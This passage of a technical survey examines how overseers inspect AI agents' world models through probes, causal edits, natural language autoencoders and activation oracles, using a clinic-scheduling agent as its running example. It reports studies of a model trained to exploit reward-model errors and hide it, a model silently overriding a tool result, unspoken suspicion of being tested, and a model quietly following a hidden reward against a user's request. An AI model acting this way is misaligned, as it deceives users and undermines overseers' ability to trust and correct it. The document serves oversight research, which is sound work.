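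This is an ordinary misprediction. The simulator had no information about the variable, so it filled in the most common value, as the clinic agent did with a six-minute consultation. The predicted output did not show whether the simulator had been given the value or had filled it in.

Imgrund and colleagues trace such errors to several causes, some of which better training cannot remove:

- **Running time.** No method can work out how long every possible program will take without running it, and the answer also depends on the processor, the memory and the network.
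- **Randomness.** When two processes race each other, either may finish first, but the simulator predicts a single outcome.
- **Missing knowledge.** The simulator may not know the machine's settings or which version of a program it has. The workspace variable belongs here.

On short scripts meant to be hard to predict, the better of the two simulators matched the real output about half the time. Both tended to predict success, so they did worse on scripts that failed. This bias is a problem in a safety check, which is meant to catch failures.

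The written reasoning can reveal such a guess. One of the simulators predicted that a network connection was up on a machine that had none, and its reasoning referred to a "typical Linux/sandbox environment with networking". A reviewer who saw the word "typical" could have checked the actual machine. A harness could automate this check by reading the real value of every variable in a command before using the prediction. Time limits would deal with many of the errors about running time.

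### Reading the state with a probe

When there is no text to read, an overseer can try to read the hidden state with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a given fact from a network's activations. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used probes on IRIS and DIAMOND, two simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each screen into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. DIAMOND generates the next screen by diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step.

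Zhang recorded the activations for 10,000 frames of each game and trained probes to predict the score and the positions of the ball and paddle. The true values came from the game's memory. The table gives R² for Breakout, where 1 means a perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative number means worse than that.

| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
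| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw screen, no simulator | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect figures are the least informative, because a probe can read the paddle and the score just as well from the raw screen. The ball is better evidence that the networks make information easier to read, because a simple probe can find its position in both simulators but not on the screen. In IRIS, however, a probe of the screen encoder already reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that makes the predictions adds only 0.02.

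A failed probe is weak evidence that a model's activations lack information about a variable. In one late layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position, while a small neural network reading the same activations scored 0.91. The layer encoded the position in a form that the linear probe couldn't use.

A probe that works on real screens may also fail during a rollout. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) compares hidden states for the same stretch of a simple control task and finds that two paths of states drift apart when they should coincide. If the states in a rollout look different from those the probe was trained on, its readings become unreliable in the part of the prediction an overseer most wants to see.

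### Pushing on the state

Even an accurate probe doesn't establish that the simulator uses the fact it reads. To test that, a researcher can make a causal intervention, changing the internal state to see whether later predictions change. Zhang did this in a middle layer of IRIS on Breakout by adding a push along the direction that a probe had found:

h′ = h + α·w

where h is the hidden state, w is the probe's direction and α is the strength of the push. Stronger pushes changed the predicted next tokens more, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. At the largest push reported, α = 40, moving along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as moving along the ball's.

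Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations. The result does show that its predictions are sensitive to those directions, but the test measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to where the push should have put it. Pushing a network's state further in almost any direction might disturb its predictions more. Stronger evidence would be a push that moves the predicted ball three squares to the left and changes nothing else.

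### A common tool for recording and replay

Researchers have mostly had to rewrite such tests for each simulator. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software called WorldModelLens to address this. To connect a simulator, a developer writes an adapter with four functions, which supply the starting state, encode an observation, move to the next state and draw a code. The same tools can then record activations at each time step, generate imagined rollouts, and replay a recorded run with one activation changed.

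The software also calculates a surprise score for each step:

surprise = D_KL( q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the simulator's estimate of the current code after the observation and its guess beforehand. Suppose a clinic simulator guesses that there is a 90% chance two people are waiting and a 10% chance three are. After reading the screen, it changes these probabilities to 10% and 90%. The surprise is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. It would be zero if the probabilities hadn't changed.

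An overseer can tell from high surprise that the rollout had started to go wrong. Low surprise is less reassuring because both distributions come from the simulator. If its codes don't record how ill the patients are, a very ill patient causes no surprise. No one can calculate surprise for a course of action the agent rejected, because there is no observation to compare with the guess.

The software has adapters for Dreamer, IRIS and several other families, but Challagundla and colleagues have so far tested it in depth only on I-JEPA, a network that predicts hidden parts of images. I-JEPA takes no actions, so the test gives little evidence of how the software would handle an agent's rollouts. In three of the network's four layers, the researchers found no reliable link between the parts of an image the network attended to most and the parts that mattered most to its prediction, so a map of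 the network's attention can mislead a reviewer.

In the same test, a step took 202.5 milliseconds without the software, 227.4 with it installed but idle, and 1,360.4 with every activation recorded. An overseer could leave the software installed and idle, which makes each step about 12% slower. Recording everything makes a step take 6.7 times as long, so it is better suited to selected episodes. Some of the adapters rebuild a simulator's design without loading its published weights, so an auditor must also check that the recorded network is the one the agent uses.

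### Imagined effects against real ones

The tests so far look at the simulator alone. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compares the imagined effects of actions with their real effects. The audit has three stages, and a simulator must pass each one before the next result means anything:

1. Can a probe read the quantity of interest from hidden states based on real observations?
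2. When different actions really are carried out, can the same probe detect the difference in the states that follow?
3. When the simulator imagines the same actions from the same starting point, does it predict the right difference?

The main test used Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The quantity of interest was the speed of its body after five steps, and the actions differed in how they drove its joints. Vakalis tested three versions of LeWorldModel, a simulator trained on video without any information about the task, and five of PreJEPA, which builds on an existing image network. In a second task, Finger Spin, a simulated finger turns an object on a hinge. The figures are again R², and in the last two columns a score of 0 is no better than predicting that the actions make no difference.

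| Task and simulator | Current value | Real effect | Imagined effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, a probe could read the robot's current speed from the hidden states of all three versions of LeWorldModel, but their predictions of what actions would do were worse than predicting no effect. PreJEPA mostly predicted effects close to zero. On Finger Spin, one of the three LeWorldModel runs failed severely and the other two had some success. In every case, the probe did worse on predicted outcomes than on real ones.

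A general check of whether imagined and real states look alike would have missed the Cheetah failure. Overall, the imagined change in the hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change (cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means the same direction). Only the part related to speed was wrong. It pointed almost at right angles to the real effect and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

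Accurate reward predictions would not have helped much either. Vakalis also examined five sizes of another simulator, TD-MPC2, on Cheetah. All five predicted rewards about equally well, but the ones that made larger errors about the robot's movement generally performed worse. The largest had nearly the best reward predictions but the worst errors about movement, and its score collapsed. Five related models on one task are only weak evidence, but the result matters for systems like MuZero, where an overseer can see little besides predicted rewards and values.

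Another common check is to train several copies of a simulator and see where they disagree. With PreJEPA, disagreement tracked the size of the error fairly well when the actions resembled those of a trained agent (a rank correlation of 0.68) but not when they were random (0.03), so the check was least useful in unfamiliar situations.

Passing all three stages would show that the simulator gets one quantity right, over one number of steps and for one kind of action. It would not show that the agent's planner uses that quantity or that the agent will perform well. A failure is also limited evidence. With LeWorldModel on Cheetah, the probe captured less than a fifth of the variation in real effects, and a different probe might read the imagined states better.

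### Whether a correction lasts

*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a simulator's later predictions stay corrected after someone corrects its state once, which matters for repair as well as inspection. The tests used DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and a third simulator, STORM, which combines a sampled code with a transformer's record of earlier steps. The tasks were Crafter (a survival game), Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and CoinRun (a platform game).

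In the main test, the simulator first predicts a few steps without receiving real observations. The researchers then replace one of its internal activations with the value it would have had if the simulator had received the real observation. They let the simulator run for eight more steps without further changes and compare the result with an unmodified rollout that uses the same actions and random numbers.

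In one CoinRun example with STORM, the correction raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% in the corrected rollout and 61.3% in the uncorrected one, so the gain had shrunk from 24.2 percentage points to 8.7. Someone who checked only the corrected frame would have missed this decline and thought the problem was solved.

The table below gives the average gain in percentage points, first at the moment of correction and then over the next eight steps. Each task has its own measure of accuracy, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

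| Simulator | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIAMOND | 15.2, then 10.8 | 6.0, then 9.0 | 7.6, then 4.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.7, then 1.2 | 0.5, then 0.9 | 1.1, then 1.2 |
| STORM | 8.3, then 3.6 | 12.1, then 8.9 | 6.2, then 3.4 |

The correction helped later predictions in all nine combinations, though in five of them the benefit shrank as the rollout got longer.

This correction requires the real observation, which an overseer doesn't yet have when the simulator is predicting the future. Yao and colleagues therefore also tried ten methods that estimate the correction from earlier examples, but the estimates were much less reliable. Out of 90 combinations of method, simulator and task, 68 did worse on new data than on the data used to choose their settings, and 25 went from helping to doing harm. Training one of the methods on its effects over the next four steps,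 instead of its immediate effect, improved the average over eight steps in five of nine cases. For now, an overseer who finds an error in a hidden state is safer starting a new rollout from a fresh observation than editing that state.

A lasting correction shows that the edited part of the state can influence later predictions. The unedited predictions may still be wrong, and the agent may have chosen its action for other reasons.

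### Why a readable state may not steer the rollout

A toy simulator of the clinic shows how a probe can be right about the present and useless for the future. Its hidden state has two numbers, u and v. The simulator uses u to redraw the current screen and v to predict the next one. Three people are waiting, but the encoder has set v wrongly:

```
now:         u = 3, v = 1
next step:   v' = v + arrivals - patients seen
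             u' = v'
```

A probe on u correctly reads that three people are waiting. If one more arrives and the doctor sees nobody, there will be four, but the simulator predicts two because it computes the next step from v, which is 1. Setting v to 3 corrects the whole rollout. Changing u from 3 to 5 alters only the current picture, because the next step overwrites u.

Real simulators divide the work in similar ways. Yao and colleagues reset one part at a time to its uncorrected value to find which parts carry a correction forward. In DIAMOND, most of the correction's effect travelled through the newest generated frame. In DreamerV3, the effect travelled through the memory, h, and most of it remained when the sampled code, z, was reset. In STORM, it travelled through both the code and the record of earlier steps.

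Vakalis looked for the best place in DreamerV3 to read the current situation and got a different answer. The only part that passed at every stage of training was the full set of probabilities from which the simulator draws its code. The drawn code and the memory both failed. The two studies measured different things, so they don't prove that DreamerV3 stores its readable facts separately from the ones that drive its predictions. But an overseer who probed only the most readable part could well miss the facts that drive those predictions.

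Researchers can find a part of the hidden state that steers the rollout, at least in a small simulator. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a simulator of two colliding discs with a hidden state of 192 numbers. Changing the state once, along four directions, was enough to make the simulator continue as if one disc had been moving at a different speed, and it followed the intended course for 12 steps without further intervention. The same procedure worked on newly trained copies. The effect soon spread from those four directions through the rest of the state, so reading only those four would not have been enough to follow it.

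Edits to a disc's position failed the controls that check whether an edit changes only what it should. Liu and Chen had also trained the simulator on examples of altered speeds, which most simulators don't get, and they had an exact physics program to calculate what should have happened after each edit. Comparing real and imagined effects similarly requires the ability to return to the same starting point and try different actions. That is easy with a simulated robot and often possible with a copy of a computer system, but the clinic can't rerun Tuesday morning with eight patients an hour.

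## Predictions inside a language model's activations

A language model that drafts the clinic's schedule without notes, a script or a simulator may still predict a queue, but only in its activations. These are numbers that the model computes anew for every token it writes, with each layer of the network updating the numbers from the layer before. They must contain whatever information the model needs for the next token, and they can also contain information about words it will write much later or never write.

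### A rhyme chosen a line early

The simplest case is a model completing a rhyming couplet. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier Anthropic test on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with a line about the hunger of "a starving rabbit". Its activations already contained information about the word "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers altered the activation at that point to suggest a mouse, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time.

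Another of their examples is closer to a runtime model. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict. Its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that figure more than on the tool's result. A separate technique, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported this account. A reader of the transcript would see that the two numbers differed, but not that the model had expected 491 and based its answer on that expectation.

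### When a readable future counts as a plan

If a probe can predict a later word from earlier activations, it is tempting to conclude that the model planned the word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this isn't enough. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, yet a probe could probably predict several of its next numbers. They therefore set two conditions for latent planning, meaning planning that the model doesn't write down:

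1. **Forward planning.** An internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later, more than one token ahead.
2. **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write a lead-in that suits the word.

When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", its representation of Austin may meet only the first condition. The model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the wording that leads up to "Austin".

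Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The model can choose "an" over "a" only if it already represents the noun in some form. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To find the relevant activity, they used transcoders, which are extra networks that re-express part of a model's computation as separate features. A person can label these features, and most of them are zero at any moment.

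The largest model was the only one that reliably chose "an". Features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so it must have passed through intermediate features that help choose the article rather than directly from the "accountant" features to the word "an".

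The same models planned much less in couplets. When the rhyme features at the end of the first line were changed, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. In the earlier Anthropic work on Claude Haiku 3.5, changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it. Planning increased with size in the Qwen models, and all five models are small by current standards, so their weak results are little evidence of what the largest models do.

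### Decoding a map and a route

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for longer plans in an agent. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, received a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The researchers recorded its activations just before its written reasoning and again just before its first action.

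A small neural network, trained on the activations together with the coordinates of one square, predicted whether that square was a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent. Repeating this for every square produced a map. On 11 × 11 grids the maps were about 75% accurate, against 39% for a linear probe, so the information was in the activations but not in a simple form. The maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

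A second network decoded the next ten actions all at once, so no prediction could build on another. Predicting them one by one would be easier, but the decoder could then infer part of the plan from its own earlier predictions. After "right, right", it could guess another "right" because routes often continue in a straight line, even if the activations contained nothing about the third move. With one-shot decoding, any structure in the sequence has to come from the activations or from general patterns in the training routes.

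| What the decoder recovered | Before written reasoning | After written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squares on the map | 75% | 60% |
| The next action | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| The next five actions, all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

Reasoning seems to shift what the activations encode from the layout of the grid towards the next move. An overseer who wants the longer plan should therefore read the activations early, but even then would get only 7.3% of five-step plans right. Random guessing, which would succeed about 0.1% of the time, is a weak baseline because a decoder could beat it by learning which routes are common.

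The maps seemed to explain some of the agent's errors. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this shows that the agent was often pursuing the goal with a faulty picture of the grid. But across grid sizes, about 87% of all its moves were correct for the real grid and only 82.5% for the decoded one, so the real grid still predicted the agent's moves better. The researchers suggest this is partly because they reduced each blurred position to a single square.

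By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, none of this establishes a plan. The decoder learned to predict the agent's later actions, but those actions could be predictable because of habit. When Arghal and colleagues changed activations in a single layer, at the kind of token the probes had read, the agent's choices didn't change. Its choices changed when the researchers intervened in all layers at once, either where the prompt describes the grid or immediately before the action. As with the simulators in the previous section, the information was easiest to read in one place but affected behaviour from another.

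### Correct information and wrong choices

A model can also perform a task almost perfectly when probes cannot recover a complete picture of the task from its activations. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to write plans for Blocksworld and for a simplified delivery problem. Most versions solved nearly all new problems of the same size as those in training. Linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether a possible next action was allowed. They also detected whether the robot arm was empty, but they were poor at identifying which block was on top of which. In the earlier LLM+P example, leaving out that information produced a wrong plan.

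The models' activations also contained information that the probabilities they gave to possible actions did not always reflect. In Blocksworld, probes could separate allowed from forbidden actions using the activations of models trained on the best plans, but these models gave every allowed action a higher probability than every forbidden one in only 9% of tests. Models trained on random sequences of allowed moves did so in 80%. This difference probably arises because good plans contain only useful moves, so training on them does little to raise the probability of allowed but pointless moves.

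On problems with six to ten blocks instead of three to five, the models trained on random moves never reached the goal, but the probes could still read which actions were allowed. An auditor who relied on those readings would have wrongly concluded that the models understood the larger problems. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models used the information that the probes read.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) directly compared readings of three models' activations with the models' choices on two tasks. In one, an agent crossed a 5 × 5 grid and could see only the adjacent squares. The value of a move was the length of the shortest remaining route, given the squares the agent had seen. In the other, an agent shopped on a simulated website, and the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the agent continue 40 times from that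 click and averaging the rewards. They then trained linear probes to rank the options by value.

In the grid, the probe picked the best move while the agent chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of decisions, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%. On the shopping site, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of decisions, and only the agent was right in 8% to 13%.

These figures don't prove that the agents ranked the options correctly and then ignored the ranking. The researchers trained the probes on the right answers, so a probe may combine facts that the model holds separately and never combines itself. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the agents' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success when they first learned how activations naturally change as the values of the options change, then applied those changes in the later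 layers. When they used the probe to choose which option to favour, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%. The activations therefore contained information that could improve the agent's decisions, though the agent often didn't use it.

A probe on the clinic agent could mislead an overseer in the same way. It might correctly detect that the activations encode a prediction of a long queue at eleven o'clock, while the agent goes on booking nine patients an hour. The overseer might then wrongly assume that the agent used this prediction to make the schedule.

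### Turning an activation into a description

All of these probes need somebody to name the fact first. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead produces a description in ordinary English, without any question or list of candidates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from three copies of the same language model:

1. Record. The first copy, which training leaves unchanged, reads some text. The system saves h, its activation at one token in one layer.
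2. Describe. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives h in the place where its prompt would normally have a word. It writes a description, z, in four or five short passages.
3. Rebuild. The third copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer that h came from. It reads only the description and produces an estimate of h.
4. Improve. The system compares the estimate with the original. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to small errors.

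The objective is to minimise

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always answering with the average, and 1 is perfect. Suppose activations had only two numbers, h was (0.6, 0.8) and the estimate was (0.8, 0.6). The squared error would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If errors of that size were typical and the average activation gave an error of 0.4, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

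The objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The text stays in English because the verbaliser first trains on summaries written by another Claude model, and a penalty then limits how far it drifts from that style. The first stage brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and the rest of the training raises it to 0.6–0.8. Rewording the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French reduced the scores only slightly, so there was little sign that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code hidden in normal-looking sentences, though in theory they could.

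To run the rhyme test with this system, the researchers edited the description at the line break, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the two. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, perhaps because the reconstruction is imperfect or the plan is spread over several tokens or layers.

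### What the descriptions have uncovered

The best case for NLAs is that they revealed an assumption nobody was looking for, and that few people would have thought to train a probe to detect. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and in one transcript before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. The model appeared to assume the user was a native Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

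In a more formal test, an auditing agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it to exploit known errors in the model that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The auditor succeeded if it identified the common cause of the odd behaviours. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, so they still failed at least 85% of the time. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. The output of an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the hidden motive, while the output of one for a later layer mentioned only individual habits.

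Anthropic also used NLAs before releasing Opus 4.6, to look for suspicions of being tested that the model didn't write down. Such suspicions appeared in the descriptions for 16% of tests of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate on tests fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions tracked a real suspicion.

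Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but question whether it is a belief about being tested. A state that responds to artificial-looking prompts or the usual benchmark format would produce the same pattern. They raise a similar doubt about an experiment in which a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and pushed the activations to match, odd numbers became more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the push carries the meaning of the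 edited words, so the model may have reacted to it as it would to a new instruction. The experiment was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### False statements that still help reconstruction

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and that statements repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

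Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Even so, a separate language model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source text gave the real name of a singer known as Jonn Hart. The description was right that the text concerned a person's real name, but it listed several wrong names.

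The rate of unsupported claims only approximates the error rate for readings of the model's activations, because a correct claim can count as unsupported. For example, a statement that the model expects to write "rabbit" could be correct even though the word isn't in the text yet. But invented names and quotations are clearly errors, and an overseer has no comparable text for checking claims about what the model expects.

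More training may not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as the reconstructions improved.

False descriptions can score well because the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. If the verbaliser wrote "dental surgery, fifteen-minute slots" whenever the model handled clinic appointments, the reconstructor could learn which activation usually goes with that phrase and rebuild it accurately, even if the clinic wasn't a dental surgery and its slots were shorter. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a real example from a closely related system, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of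 the time, although simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

Two recent proposals address this. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging each claim separately and comparing the usual reconstructor's score with that of an independent one that can't have learned the verbaliser's habits. Lek and colleagues give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and have it use the description to help remove the noise, so the reward reflects more of what the description rules in or out. This limited the growth in unsupported claims while keeping most of the useful information, but the reward still doesn't depend on whether a statement is true.

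### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on examples where they know the answer, often because it was in the original prompt. An overseer can use one oracle to answer many questions that would otherwise each need their own probe.

The question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names. The researchers find such errors harder to spot than those of an NLA, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question.

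In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found a less obvious weakness. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. They then asked differently trained oracles to name the word from the copies' activations.

| Training of the oracle | Exact word recovered |
| --- | --- |
| On the original model, which had no secret | 94% |
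| On a model with a different secret word | 71% |
| On a model with the same secret word | 35% |

The last oracle did worst, although one might expect it to be the specialist. A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached it but did not appear in its answer. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers restored more of the missing word than undoing it elsewhere. The gaps between oracles were smaller when the models had learned to refuse questions about their secret, because all the oracles did worse.

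Bersia and Gaintseva link the blind spot to the word's constant presence during the oracle's training. The oracle plausibly learns to ignore a feature present in every example because it doesn't help answer any particular question. If the same happens with agents, it is a serious problem for finding hidden assumptions. If a clinic agent always treats consultations as six minutes long, an oracle trained on that agent would encounter the assumption in every training example and might learn to leave it out. An overseer would do better to start with an oracle trained on the original model and test it on copies of the agent with a known assumption planted in them.

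### Comparing the methods

| Method | What someone must know in advance | Access | Cost | Evidence that a reading is true | Use for an abstraction nobody anticipated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe or plan decoder | The fact or action sequence, with labelled examples | Activations | Low per reading; Arghal and colleagues trained their plan decoder on 3,000 runs | Accuracy on new cases; interventions can test use | Poor |
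| Feature circuit | An output to explain | Weights, activations and transcoders for that model | About one GPU-day for Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, plus labelling | Changing a feature changes the output as expected | Fair, if a person can interpret the features |
| NLA | Which layer and tokens to read | Weights for training, then activations | Training two copies of the model, then about 500 tokens of text per activation | Reconstruction only identifies the activation, so claims need a separate check | Good for finding leads |
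| Activation oracle | A question | Weights for training, then activations | About 18 hours on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model | Tests with planted facts; answers depend on the wording | Limited, because a broad question invites guesses |

NLAs take too much compute to describe every activation. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens of output, and an agent's run can be far longer. Training also takes a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

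Each NLA also reads only one layer, which may limit it more with agents than with chatbots. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, skipped individual layers while models did tasks with several rounds of tool use. In later rounds, the models depended on more layers and on deeper ones. An NLA that reads a layer well suited to the start of a task may therefore miss more as the task goes on.

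Access is the first obstacle for most organisations, because only the developer of a closed model can use these methods on it. An organisation that runs an open-weight model can use the methods itself if it saves or can recreate the activations.

Suppose the clinic has that access and applies an NLA at the few tokens where the agent settles on nine patients an hour. A description that mentions "regular appointments of equal length" would be a useful lead. The overseer could test it without having to trust the description, by changing the consultation times in the prompt and checking whether the schedule changes. If the description doesn't mention consultation length, the overseer learns very little. The verbaliser may have left it out, the information may be in another layer, or the agent may never have considered that consultations vary, in which case no method could find that thought in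 its activations.

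## What behaviour alone reveals about an agent's world model

Anyone who can run an agent can watch what it does, even though most organisations can't read its activations. An agent that reaches many different goals has to predict the results of its actions, and an auditor who picks the goals carefully can work out those predictions from the agent's choices. The choices reveal much less about how the agent stores or computes its predictions.

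### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that can pursue whatever goal someone gives them. Each goal is made of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state next or reaching it eventually. Some goals require several sub-goals in a fixed order, and some offer a choice between sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

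The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time. Suppose an agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n. Its policy, the rule that turns its history and its goal into an action, then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, and the error is at most

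|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore predict more accurately, whatever its design.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has probability P = 0.01, the error limit at depth 101 is about 0.015, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Reducing the limit to 0.001 would take goals with about 22,000 sub-goals.

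The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities stay the same over time, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent must see the whole state and always act the same way in the same circumstances. Real tasks break several of these assumptions. An agent that deletes a database may be unable to restore it, and the clinic's booking screen doesn't show who gave up and went home. The assumption that the agent is competent is weaker than it looks, because the proof needs competence only on a small set of goals.

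### One either-or choice

The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices between two goals. In the waiting-room example at the start, an agent's model gave a probability of 0.7 that booking one more patient would turn a queue of two into a queue of three. Suppose an auditor wants to find out this number without seeing the model. The agent will book a patient ten times, each time starting with two people waiting, and it can choose either of these goals:

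- Press the green button, then have the queue grow at most k times out of ten.
- Press the red button, then have the queue grow more than k times out of ten.

The buttons only show which goal the agent has chosen. An agent that plans well with its model will choose the goal that the model rates as more likely to succeed:

| k | Predicted chance of at most k | Predicted chance of more than k | First button |
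| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

From the switch from red to green at k = 7, the auditor can infer that the model's probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. Richens and colleagues get a single estimate by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of tries, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 tries, the range would be about one percentage point wide. The auditor needs only the first button press, so nobody has to carry out the ten bookings. This goal has a depth of 21, counting the button press and two sub-goals for each try (get back to a queue of two and book, then see the right outcome).

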